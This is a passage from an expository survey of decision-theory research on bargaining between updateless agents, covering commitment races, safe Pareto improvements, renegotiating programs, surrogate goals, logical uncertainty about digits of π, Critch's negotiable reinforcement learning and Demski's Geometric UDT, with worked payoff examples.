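DiGiovanni had made a similar argument in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He grants that updatelessness could prevent some foolish commitments. If an agent would have committed to a demand only because it had overlooked another impartial way to divide the gains, it can instead do what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted. But two updateless agents who both ignore each other's demands still face simultaneous Chicken, possibly with different priors.

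So all three accept that knowledge does not in itself harm an updateless agent. They disagree about Yudkowsky's claim that an agent which exploits another's knowledge should lose by it. An agent that demands 6 from a party who will adapt gets 6 instead of 5, without punishing anyone for learning. The other party can remove this gain with a policy of refusing such demands. But the policy deters the demander only if the demander takes it into account, and an updateless demander may have decided to ignore it for the same reason that the refuser decided to ignore the demand. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't explain why their policies would be compatible.

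According to Soto, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be capable enough to coordinate. Soto doubts that capability is sufficient, because the task gets harder as the players become more capable. A more capable Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. One therefore can't infer that such agents would coordinate from how well they do at other tasks, though they might still succeed.

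DiGiovanni's closed channel also suggests an exception to the claim that updateless agents never need to stay ignorant. Alice stays ignorant because she can't yet prove that she won't change her demand in response to what she learns. If Bob could verify that she was updateless, she could leave the channel open.

### Refusing some unfair demands

Early demands pay in the demand game because a party who waits always accepts what is left. It could instead refuse just often enough that the demander gains nothing. If 5 is the fair share and the other party demands 6, it accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The demander then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, and would have done better to ask for 5. For a demand of 8, the limit is 5/8. (These fractions are an original calculation, like the game.)

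Against a demand of 6, the refuser gets about 3.3 on average instead of the 4 it would get by always accepting, and it loses the full 4 each time it refuses. An agent that updates on the demand would therefore accept every time. An updateless agent can still follow the policy, just as Alice can carry out her threat to retaliate against Bob's theft.

Refusing in proportion also means that small disagreements about fairness rarely lead to conflict. If one party considers 5 fair and the other asks for 5.1, they still agree about 98% of the time, whereas they would end in conflict if the first party refused every demand above 5.

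In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni calls this approach the Fair Policy and argues that it solves the whole problem only under one of two assumptions. The first is that nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt it. He thinks this would require agents that commit before they communicate to share an entire decision procedure, not just a decision theory. They would have to model the problem the same way and notice the same evidence about others. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent meets, so agents with different experience may arrive at different procedures.

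The other assumption is that an agent's opponent will choose its demand as a best response to the agent's policy. DiGiovanni asks why the agent should be confident of this, given that it didn't choose its own policy as a response to the opponent's.

In the demand game, we can calculate how many parties would have to refuse. Suppose a demander can't tell who will refuse. Let *f* be the share of parties who accept a demand of 6 with probability *q*, while the rest always accept. The demander expects

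$$6\,\big(1 - f(1-q)\big)$$

which is at most 5 only if *f*(1 − *q*) is at least 1/6. If everyone uses the policy, accepting 5/6 of the time is enough. If half of them do, they have to accept no more than 2/3 of the time. If fewer than one in six do, the demander still gains even if they refuse every time.

### Making conflict less costly

Another approach is to leave the demands as they are and change what happens when they clash. A commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested commitments that do limited damage. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share that its own demand would leave. It also destroys another half a percentage point for each point by which it ends up short of its demand. Two sides that each demand 51% would end up with 47% each instead of nothing, and two that each demand 60% would end up with 20% each.

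Giving each party 2 units after a clash looks better for everyone, but it also makes an early demand less risky. In the symmetric equilibrium of the demand game, each party then commits with probability 1/3. The probability of conflict rises from 4% to 11%, and each party's expected payoff falls from 4.8 to 4.67.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement in 2022. It is a change to a game that leaves neither party worse off, however the original game would have gone. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, or on what would have happened without the change. One way to do this is to improve all the outcomes together, so that each party's incentives stay the same.

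*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken in which the column driver has an extra action, Concede, that is always worse for that driver than swerving.

| | Straight | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Nobody expects the column driver to concede, although that gives the highest total payoff. The drivers now agree to play a different game first. Each writes "straight" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and they reveal the slips together. They have bound themselves to act as follows:

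- If only the row driver wrote "straight", the column driver concedes and the row driver pays it 3.
- If only the column driver wrote "straight", it concedes and receives 5.
- If both wrote "swerve", the column driver concedes and receives 4.
- If both wrote "straight", they hold a lottery in which both swerve with probability 7/12 and crash with probability 5/12.

| What they wrote | Straight | Swerve |
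|---|---|---|
| Straight | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff *v* has become *v*/2 + 2.5. No outcome is worse for either driver, and most are better. The incentives haven't changed, since in both games a driver should go straight only if she thinks the probability that the other will go straight is below 1/6. To keep the incentives the same, the drivers have to accept a real chance of a crash. If they had raised only the crash payoff, from −9 to −2, that threshold would have risen to 2/5.

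The improvement is safe only if the drivers play the new game as they would have played the old one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that this holds for any two games with the same strategic structure. The assumption is reasonable for agents that maximise expected utility, because every comparison between actions has the same result in both games. It is less reliable for an agent that bases its decisions on some other feature, such as the size of the worst loss.

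### How widely safe Pareto improvements apply

The example relied on an action that nobody would normally take. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that payments can sometimes produce a safe Pareto improvement without such an action. Suppose the payoffs in Chicken are (6, 1) if only the row driver goes straight, (1, 5) if only the column driver does, (3, 3) if both swerve and (−9, −9) if they crash. The highest total is 7, at (6, 1), so there is something to gain in every other outcome. An agreement can raise the row driver's payoffs in those three outcomes from 1, 3 and −9 to 2, 3.6 and −6 without changing the column driver's payoffs.

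With payments, such an improvement always exists if none of the outcomes that the players might reach has the highest possible total. If some of them do, it exists only if at least one player meets three conditions:

- The player gets the same payoff in all the outcomes with the highest total.
- This is either the best or the worst payoff that the player might get.
- The player has at least one other possible payoff.

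These conditions follow from the need to preserve incentives. If an outcome has the highest total payoff, no player can gain there unless another loses, so its payoffs must stay fixed. Each player's new payoffs must be a straight-line function of the old ones, and if such a function leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged.

The demand game fails this test because the splits 6–4, 5–5 and 4–6 all have the highest total, 10, but each gives a party a different payoff. So payments between the parties can't produce a safe Pareto improvement, even though conflict leaves both with nothing.

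Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose selling a certificate to an outsider. In the demand game, the parties could write their choices on slips of paper and agree never to fight. If both write "commit", they hand all 10 units to whoever holds the certificate, which they sold beforehand. A buyer who expects the symmetric equilibrium, where both write "commit" 4% of the time, would value the certificate at 0.4 units. The parties share the price equally, so each gains 0.2 in every outcome and expects 5 instead of 4.8. Their incentives don't change, because the 0.2 doesn't depend on what they write.

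The parties must not make any other commitments before the sale, since a party could raise the price by committing to something that makes conflict more likely. This is hard to ensure in a race, where each party wants to commit as soon as it can. The buyer must also have no influence over the parties' choices, and the price must stay hidden until they have chosen.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared the methods on 50,000 random two-player games at each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Games played with slips of paper and payments produced safe Pareto improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But random payoffs rarely resemble the division of a fixed total, so we can't tell from these results how often the method would work in bargaining.

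They also found that payments tend to make it harder to choose among the available improvements, because the players can use payments to shift gains from one to the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the difficulty of choosing the *selection problem*. Two parties who couldn't agree on a split may also fail to agree on a safe Pareto improvement.

### A guarantee for program games

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other. In the main example, two people's assistants each choose one of three slots for a meeting. Slot 1 gives payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person may think the other's program will probably give way, and so submit one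 that always insists on their own favourite slot. If both do this, they don't meet.

They can avoid this with programs that *renegotiate*. Such a program contains a default program and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both players. The set can depend on the other program.
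4. If the two sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise both programs carry out their defaults.

Because each player names a set of outcomes, the players don't have to propose exactly the same one. The set has to depend on the other player's program because an outcome that helps against one opponent might replace a better one against another.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can, without expecting to lose anything, agree to renegotiate at least far enough to get the lowest payoff it has in any efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 for each person in the meeting example, and 4 for each player in the demand game if the only efficient splits are 6–4, 5–5 and 4–6. If both players made early demands for 6, each would then get 4 instead of nothing, the same as if it had given in to the other's demand.

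A player can safely accept such a fallback because it doesn't reward the opponent for bargaining hard. The outcomes the player adds to its set can raise the opponent's payoff only up to the opponent's guaranteed minimum, so an opponent that would already have got more gains nothing from them.

The proof doesn't assume a Nash equilibrium. Each player has beliefs about the other's program, which may be wrong, and submits a program that is best given those beliefs. But the result has other assumptions:

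- The players submit their programs at the same time, can read each other's code exactly, and use only programs that stop.
- Each is certain that the other's program won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the programs don't renegotiate, the other responds as it would have done to the default alone.
- If a player adds fallback outcomes of the kind described, the other changes its own set only by adding similar outcomes.
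- If the players add outcomes that both like at least as much as the current choice, the agreed rule doesn't make either worse off.
- A player who is indifferent between accepting more outcomes and accepting fewer accepts more.

The guarantee can also be very small. If the parties in the demand game could divide the 10 units in any way, one efficient outcome would give everything to one party, and the guaranteed payoff would fall to 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no general guarantee can be higher, because in any game of partly conflicting interests, some beliefs leave the players with no more than the guaranteed payoff.

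### Reasons to refuse a safe Pareto improvement

The guarantee takes the players' defaults as given, but in the demand game, a fallback of 4 each after a clash changes which default is best. A player who commits to an early demand then gets 6 if the other waits and 4 if the other also commits. A player who waits gets 5 if the other waits and 4 if the other commits. Committing is never worse, so both players may as well commit. They then get 4 each, which is less than the 4.8 they expected in the symmetric equilibrium without the fallback.

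The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda compares this danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A party may refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it expects other participants to demand more, or because it worries that those who refuse will bargain harder against it. The parties may also insist on different improvements.

One answer to the first worry is *participation independence*, which means that a party makes the same demand whether or not the other takes part. This may not be enough. A party could demand 60% in both cases only because it expected the improvement to protect it. If it had known from the start that the other would refuse to take part, it might have demanded 50%. The stricter condition of *foreknowledge independence* requires the party to make the demand it would have made with that knowledge. Researchers at the Center haven't settled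 whether the stricter condition is necessary.

Both conditions concern what a party would have done in other circumstances, which is hard to prove. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes an AI system that expects another to back down in a fight. The first system refuses a procedure that would soften the conflict, because the second could then risk demanding more. The second could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have bargained without the procedure.

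The agenda also raises doubts about the assumptions in the proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues. In unpublished work, the Center's researchers found that the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitments, but they have yet to check this precisely. The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation is easier to defend if agents respond to the details of each other's programs. An agent might instead respond only to whether its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more if it does. The published program is also flawed because it offers its fallback even to an opponent that has started to renegotiate more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems like a simple fix, but the researchers still have to confirm that it works.

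A *surrogate goal* might be easier to verify. Suppose Bob expects someone to threaten to burn down his house. He arranges to give in exactly as often to threats to tear up a certain worthless piece of paper. If tearing up the paper is slightly easier for the threatener, she will threaten the paper instead. When Bob refuses, he loses only the paper, and neither of them has gained a reason to demand more or concede less. An artificial agent could build this goal into a successor and let it do all the bargaining, so that others would only have to verify the successor's goal.

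According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the paper has something to lose when it decides how firmly to resist threats. If it made that decision before adopting the goal, it could be reckless, because it would know that the threats would later fall on something worthless. The threatener would then have a reason to ignore the paper and threaten the house.

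## What the agents are supposed not to know

How firmly an agent decides to resist threats depends on what it knows about them when it decides. The deals an updateless agent makes also depend on what it is supposed to know, because it judges them as if it were still ignorant of facts it may have learned long ago. A formal problem therefore has to specify which facts the agent is supposed not to know, and whether the other party is ignorant of them too. For a coin toss, it is natural to use what the agent knew before the toss, but there is no such earlier moment for a mathematical fact, because it could never have turned out differently.

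### The millionth digit of π

The original version of Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* uses the millionth digit of π instead of the coin. Clippy wins if the digit is odd, and Staply wins if it is even. As before, the winner can make 10¹⁰ of its own product or hand over control so that the loser can make 10²⁰ of its own. Omega finds that the digit is odd, and Clippy gets the same answer on its internal calculator. Staply then tells Clippy to hand over control, since Clippy would have agreed to an exchange before it knew the digit.

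An agent that hasn't computed the digit might give each result a probability of ½, which gives the same expected payoffs as a fair coin. But this ½ expresses logical uncertainty. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the world in which Staply wins is impossible, whereas a coin that landed heads could have landed tails.

Vladimir Slepnev made the case for handing over in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). He used counterfactual mugging with the digit as the coin, which he considered equivalent:

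1. A good decision theory does whatever the agent would have committed itself to doing.
2. Making a commitment is like writing a successor program that will face the problem later.
3. Suppose that the agent can't compute the digit when it writes the successor, but the successor will be able to.
4. The agent has only one thing to decide, which is whether the successor pays when Omega asks.
5. This is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit has one parity and loses $100 if it has the other.
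6. An agent that gives each parity a probability of ½ takes the bet, so it writes a successor that pays even after proving that the digit went the wrong way.

By step 1, the agent should also pay if it faces Omega itself. It would then need a permanent "logical prior" over mathematical statements and have to keep caring about impossible worlds. Slepnev found this startling, since to the successor it looks like paying because 2 + 2 = 4.

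Nesov argued that Clippy should keep control. In his view, agents can coordinate without a past commitment by setting aside whatever they don't all know, working out a joint strategy from the rest, and then each applying it to its own situation. Agents on the two sides of a coin toss see different results, so they have to set the result aside. But Clippy and Staply can both compute the digit, so they can use it. Their joint strategy then gives weight only to the world where the digit is odd. Staply has nothing to offer in that world, so Clippy keeps control.

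This relies on a distinction between observations and mathematical facts. An updateless agent can observe which possible world it is in and still care about the others, but it learns from a mathematical fact which worlds are possible at all. Nesov also objected to step 4, because the agent could write a successor whose action depends on the digit. Another commenter pointed out that this adds nothing, since Omega asks for payment only if the digit is unfavourable to the agent.

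Dai then asked Nesov to suppose that Omega explains the game before Clippy can compute the digit, and offers to replace Clippy with an AI that will hand over control. Accepting looks better for the same reason it did before a coin toss, and Dai asked which decision theory would refuse. Nesov replied that he no longer knew the right decision. He suggested that there might be four agents to coordinate, the actual winner and loser and an impossible pair with their roles reversed, and that all four would have to ignore the digit. He later argued again for keeping control, because the loser has no leverage, but withdrew that too in an edit.

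Steps 2 to 6 of Slepnev's argument, like the stability argument for paying Omega, support only binding oneself beforehand. Someone who rejects step 1 can therefore accept the other steps and still keep control.

The digit also causes a problem that the coin doesn't. Clippy's decision depends on what Staply would have done if the digit had been even and Staply had checked it. A commenter on Slepnev's post objected that this is undefined, because anyone who checked the digit would find that it is odd. One proposed remedy compares the lengths of proofs. Any statement that begins "if the digit is even" is provable, because its premise is false, so Omega could accept whichever of "the agent pays" and "the agent doesn't pay" has the shorter proof from that premise. But if there were a very short proof that the digit is odd, this rule could penalise an agent for something it can't affect. Soares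 and Fallenstein argue that decision theory needs an account of such *counterpossibles*, suppositions that contradict logic. Until there is one, the dependence assumption in a toy problem with a logical coin has to include what each party would do in the impossible case.

The problem also has to state how Omega chose the digit. A commenter noted that if Omega picks a position at random and then looks up that digit, Clippy should cooperate, because the random choice works like an ordinary coin toss. Others argued that about half of all such digits are even, so an agent that always hands over does better across all such games. Nesov answered that an agent who reasons this way is coordinating with the players of other games, and that the problem should then be restated to include them.

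### How far back to go

If Staply is right about the millionth digit, Dai asked, what deal would Clippy have made before it knew that the first digit of π is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2? If Staply is wrong, should Clippy also refuse to exchange control before it knows the digit?

The size of the prizes makes this question harder. As with hints about the coin, a Clippy whose utility is proportional to paperclips should make the exchange unless it is almost certain to win. So it isn't enough to go back to a time when Clippy was fairly sure of the digit. Even a one-in-a-billion doubt about whether 1 + 1 = 2 would justify handing control to someone who lost because 1 + 1 is 2.

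One commenter on Dai's post suggested going back to the first moment when someone could have made a general commitment on the agent's behalf. For an artificial agent, this is when the programmer writes it. If the programmer knows the first digit of π but not the millionth, the agent should be updateless only about the millionth. This answer is definite but somewhat arbitrary, since a programmer who happened to have looked up the millionth digit would build a Clippy that keeps control.

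It also matters whether the two programmers knew the same things. Suppose, in a variant of Dai's game, that Staply's programmer had looked up the digit and Clippy's had not. If the digit is odd, Staply was certain from the start that it would lose, so it loses nothing by promising to hand over control if it wins. If the digit is even, Staply was certain it would win, so it makes no such promise. Clippy can gain from the exchange only if Staply wins and hands over control, which never happens, so Clippy should refuse even though its own prior is ½.

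*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies this question with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin is biased, and every bias is equally likely. The agent sees some demonstration tosses before the real one. Whether it should pay depends on what Omega considers when the coin lands tails.

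- In version A, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing *these* demonstration tosses. The agent should then pay only if the demonstrations put the probability of heads below 10/11.
- In version B, Omega considers every series of demonstrations that the agent might have seen, and pays $100 with the overall probability that the agent would have paid. The agent should then pay whatever the demonstrations show.

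For example, suppose 18 demonstration tosses all land heads, which makes the probability of heads on the next toss 19/20. In version A, paying has an expected gain of 1/20 × $100 = $5 and an expected cost of 19/20 × $10 = $9.50, so the agent should refuse. In version B, the expected gain is based on the overall probability of tails, which is ½, so it is ½ × $100 = $50 and the agent should pay.

UDT treats a piece of information as settled exactly when Omega does. In Dai's game, this suggests that Clippy should decide from as early a state of knowledge as Staply would. Clippy has a reason to ignore the digit if a victorious Staply would hand over control only to a Clippy that ignores it, but no reason if Staply's decision takes the digit as given. This is better than a fixed starting point, but it helps only once someone has specified how Staply would decide.

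Going back as far as possible also has a practical drawback. Demski and colleagues discuss logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further computation. The early probabilities can be almost anything, because the method has had no time to make them coherent, so an agent that judged everything by them would be following an arbitrary policy. Their remedy would be an agent that acts as though it had updated on its later calculations whenever that is advantageous. Nobody has yet shown how to build one, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking for longer.

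### Parties with different beliefs

Dai compared Clippy and Staply to two people who are building an AI together and don't know how powerful it will be. They could fix the weights on their two utility functions now, or have the AI apply a bargaining solution once it knows more. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch studied a version of this problem in which the two people also disagree about what the machine will observe.

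In his model, the two players choose a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. Player *i* has a utility function *U*ᵢ and probabilities *P*ᵢ. Each player judges a policy by their own beliefs. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ such that, after any series of observations *h*, the machine chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

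$$w_1 P_1(h)\, E_1[U_1 \mid h, a] + w_2 P_2(h)\, E_2[U_2 \mid h, a]$$

Here *P*ᵢ(*h*) is the probability that player *i* gave to these observations, given what the machine had done so far. The machine therefore gives more priority to the *utility* of the player whose *beliefs* predicted the observations better. Suppose the starting weights are equal, and player 1 gave an event a probability of 0.9 while player 2 gave it 0.1. If the event happens, the weights become ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio is 1 to 9.

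Critch's example shows why both players accept this. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20, all of it at 30 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Under a policy that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake equally would give each of them 20, so both prefer the policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour that each expects to win.

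Critch shows that any machine that keeps the same weights whatever it sees is worse than this policy for at least one of the players. In the proof of the general theorem, he imagines a weighted coin. If it lands heads, the world works as player 1 believes and player 1's utility is the right one to pursue. If it lands tails, the same is true for player 2. A Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for a single agent that is uncertain how this coin landed, and the shift in weights is that agent's ordinary updating about the coin. If the players have the same beliefs, nothing the machine sees is evidence about how the coin landed, so the weights never change.

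The robot gives one player the whole cake only if Alice and Bob disagree strongly, because 30 for one is better than 20 for each only when one player's weight is more than twice the other's. If Alice and Bob were only 60% sure of their predictions, the ratio of their weights would be 3 to 2 and the robot would split the cake.

The players are better off only according to their own beliefs. If the cake is in fact equally likely to look red or green, the bet gives each player 15 on average, less than the 20 from splitting. Critch therefore calls it a critical assumption that each player knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change their own. If Alice thinks Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should revise her prediction, or offer him some control over the machine in return for the information.

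The theorem gives a partial answer to Dai's question about the jointly built AI. The builders can agree on starting weights now, as long as they let later observations shift the weights. But it doesn't determine those starting weights. As Critch notes, a policy that serves only player 1 also satisfies his condition, so the players still need a bargaining solution and a disagreement point. Bob also has to be bound, because once the cake looks red he would prefer any other division.

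### A veil over who exists

Alice and Bob know who they are when they bargain, but in Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade* the negotiation takes place before the universe begins. Agent 1 will exist with probability *p*₁ and agent 2 with *p*₂. Armstrong imagines a "waiting soul" for each utility function, and the souls agree on terms.

Armstrong weights each utility function by its agent's probability of existing, so that any agent that comes to exist maximises *p*₁*U*₁ + *p*₂*U*₂. Equal weights would give an agent that is almost certain never to exist as much influence as one that certainly will. Suppose agent 1 is certain to exist and agent 2 has a 1% chance. Agent 1 will then give up as much as 0.01 units of its own utility to provide one unit for agent 2. If agent 2 exists, it will give up as much as 100 units of its own utility to provide one for agent 1.

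Armstrong contrasts this with a deal in which each utility counts only if its agent exists. Agent 1's terms stay the same, because agent 2 still has a 1% chance of existing. But if agent 2 exists, it knows that agent 1 does too, so it now counts both utilities equally. If the two agents could never exist together, neither would have any reason to help the other under this deal, whereas the waiting souls would still trade. The dispute about the digit of π is similar, because Nesov argues for keeping control by giving no weight to a world that turns out not to exist.

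Armstrong's weights depend only on each agent's chance of existing, while Critch's depend on how well each player predicts. The waiting souls have no competing predictions, so they have nothing to bet on. They also need a prior under which their own existence is uncertain, which UDT doesn't require.

### Possibilities an agent had not thought of

So far, each agent's prior has covered everything that could happen. But an agent that commits in a hurry may overlook some possibilities altogether. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it later becomes aware of a possibility it overlooked.

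In one version of Chicken, Alice faces a driver who can predict her policy perfectly and makes the best reply to it. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other goes straight, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is to go straight whatever she sees, because the predictor will then swerve. She hasn't considered that some drivers are reckless and go straight no matter what. This possibility occurs to her only when she sees the other driver going straight.

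A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its plan as if the new possibility had not occurred to it, so a closed-minded Alice crashes. An *open-minded* agent asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, and follows the policy that would then have been best. If Alice should have given reckless drivers a probability *p*, always going straight has an ex ante value of −10*p*, and swerving when the other driver goes straight has a value of −1. She should therefore swerve if *p* is above 1/10. She doesn't raise *p* when she sees the other driver going straight, whereas an agent that updated on that would swerve whatever *p* was.

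But an ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's open mind. If *p* is above 1/10, the predictor foresees that going straight will make her think of reckless drivers and swerve, so it goes straight. Alice then gets −1 from a driver who would have swerved for a closed-minded agent. Macé and colleagues show that in some problems no policy is both best ex ante and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the policy that is best ex ante, which seems right in this example because if *p* is ½, Alice loses 5 on average with a closed mind and 1 with an open mind.

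They don't say how to choose *p*, and treat the method for setting priors as an input to their model. One popular idea in philosophy is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed when a new one is discovered, but this doesn't determine the new one's probability. Critics add that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones look relative to one another. Two open-minded agents could therefore discover the same possibility and still judge their deal from different priors.

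### Demski's defence of changing the prior

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Abram Demski argued that an updateless agent sometimes has to change its prior even if nothing new has occurred to it. His first example is a counterfactual mugging that Omega repeats every week using the same coin toss. Omega asks for $100 each week if the coin landed tails, and would have paid $10,000 each week if it had landed heads. UDT recommends paying forever, because the comparison is the same every week. Demski expects that many people who would pay the first time would feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the coin were a digit of π. He later accepted that the example persuades mainly those who already agree with him.

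His other example is Lizard World. The agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of being born on Earth, where it will face a counterfactual mugging, and a 50% chance of being born among lizards. The lizards reward any agent whose policy is to update in all other situations. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, the best policy is to refuse Omega on Earth, and a UDT agent still refuses after a lifetime of evidence that it lives on Earth. No-mega raises the same problem, but Demski draws a more general lesson here. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will include many possibilities like Lizard World.

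A commenter objected that any Bayesian agent has this problem, since it might believe, for example, that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that an agent that updates can lose such a belief as it sees more evidence, whereas a UDT agent always uses the probability in its prior. This difference is real, though a prior that gave little weight to such beings would help both agents.

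Demski considered a rule under which an agent eventually treats each fact it has learned as settled. Such an agent would pay Omega for a while, then stop. He didn't endorse the rule as a principle of rationality, and an agent that follows it has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand. His main argument for the rule is that we are uncertain which prior an agent should be updateless about. Suppose we had two candidates, and an AI using an even mixture of them would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. If the AI could find out which was right, we would want it to switch to that prior completely.

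He also sketched an alternative based on bargaining between the branches of an agent's prior. Suppose the agent has $500 and maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails. Omega will ask it for $100 five times, all on the same coin toss.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
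| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice is best, whereas plain UDT would pay all five times. This result depends on setting the disagreement point at zero wealth in each branch. If the tails branch instead kept its $500 when there was no agreement, it could only lose by paying, so there would be no bargain to make.

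### Geometric UDT

Demski turned this sketch into a definite rule in *Geometric UDT* (2025). In his motivating problem, an AI has to learn whether humans value puppies or rainbows. The two are equally likely, and the AI will find out which is true within seconds. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

Each hypothesis might count only what the AI does in the world where that hypothesis is true. Demski also considers hypotheses that count what the AI does, or would have done, in both worlds, and calls them "nosy neighbours". For example, someone who values puppies may also care about puppies in a detailed simulation of the other world. The table gives the expected utility of each policy.

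| Policy | Each hypothesis counts its own world | Each counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Whatever the humans in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| The opposite | 0 | 95 |

A UDT agent learns what humans value and provides it if each hypothesis about human values assigns value only to what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true. But if both hypotheses are "nosy", meaning they also assign value to what happens in each other's worlds, the agent makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

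Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses *h*.
2. Take the policy of an agent that updates, π₀, as the disagreement point.
3. For each hypothesis, work out how much a policy π would gain over π₀ if that hypothesis were true.
4. Choose the policy with the highest product of gains, as in the Nash solution:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \prod_{h} \big( E_h[U \mid \pi] - E_h[U \mid \pi_0] \big)$$

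Demski also suggests adjusting each hypothesis's weight for its probability, so that the result depends less on how one divides up the prior.

In the table's nosy case, the hypotheses have nothing to trade. Providing what the humans value gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100, and neither can get more without the other getting less, so Geometric UDT keeps that policy. A trade becomes possible with the following change to the numbers, which is not Demski's. Suppose both hypotheses count both worlds, but a puppy-filled world is worth only 30 if its humans value puppies, and still 90 if they value rainbows. Rainbows are worth 100 in either world.

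Let the AI give a share *x* of the puppy-valuing world to rainbows, and a share *y* of the rainbow-valuing world to puppies. Compared with updating, the puppy hypothesis gains 90*y* − 30*x* and the rainbow hypothesis gains 100*x* − 100*y*. Raising both shares in proportion increases both gains, so *x* = 1. The product of the gains is then (90*y* − 30)(100 − 100*y*), which is highest at *y* = 2/3.

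| Policy | Value if humans value puppies | Value if humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT (always rainbows) | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Updating | 30 | 100 | 65 |
| Geometric UDT | 60 | 133 | 97 |

Whichever hypothesis is true, geometric UDT does better than updating, and it averages only about 3 less than UDT. Demski notes that such a policy always maximises expected utility under *some* prior, which he calls the fair prior, as opposed to the agent's honest prior. Here the fair prior gives the puppy hypothesis a probability of 10/19 instead of ½. But every value of *y* is equally good under this prior, so it alone doesn't determine the deal.

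The main objection in the comments is that always making rainbows is correct. If which world is real makes no difference under either hypothesis, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if "half puppies, half rainbows" described what we want. He argued that if it instead describes our uncertainty about what we really value, Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they are. The commenter replied that this uncertainty makes no difference if both hypotheses are nosy.

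Demski's guarantee holds in comparison with updating, but not with UDT. If humans really value rainbows, Geometric UDT gives them 133 when UDT would have given them 200. Geometric UDT acts as insurance by raising the worst case from UDT's 0 to 60. An agent that maximises expected utility under its honest prior has no reason to want that insurance, so the commenter is right about that agent. The insurance appeals to someone who doubts that a single average over possible values is the right standard.

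Multiplying the gains also causes problems. A third hypothesis might say that humans hate puppies exactly as much as the first says they love them. Anything that one of these gains, the other loses, so every acceptable policy has a product of zero. The AI could raise the value for the rainbow hypothesis from 100 to about 167 without affecting the other two, but the rule gives it no reason to. Another commenter noted that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the example with two hypotheses, making nothing would lose 30 and 100, for a product of 3,000, while the deal's product is only 1,000. The rule therefore has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis worse off.

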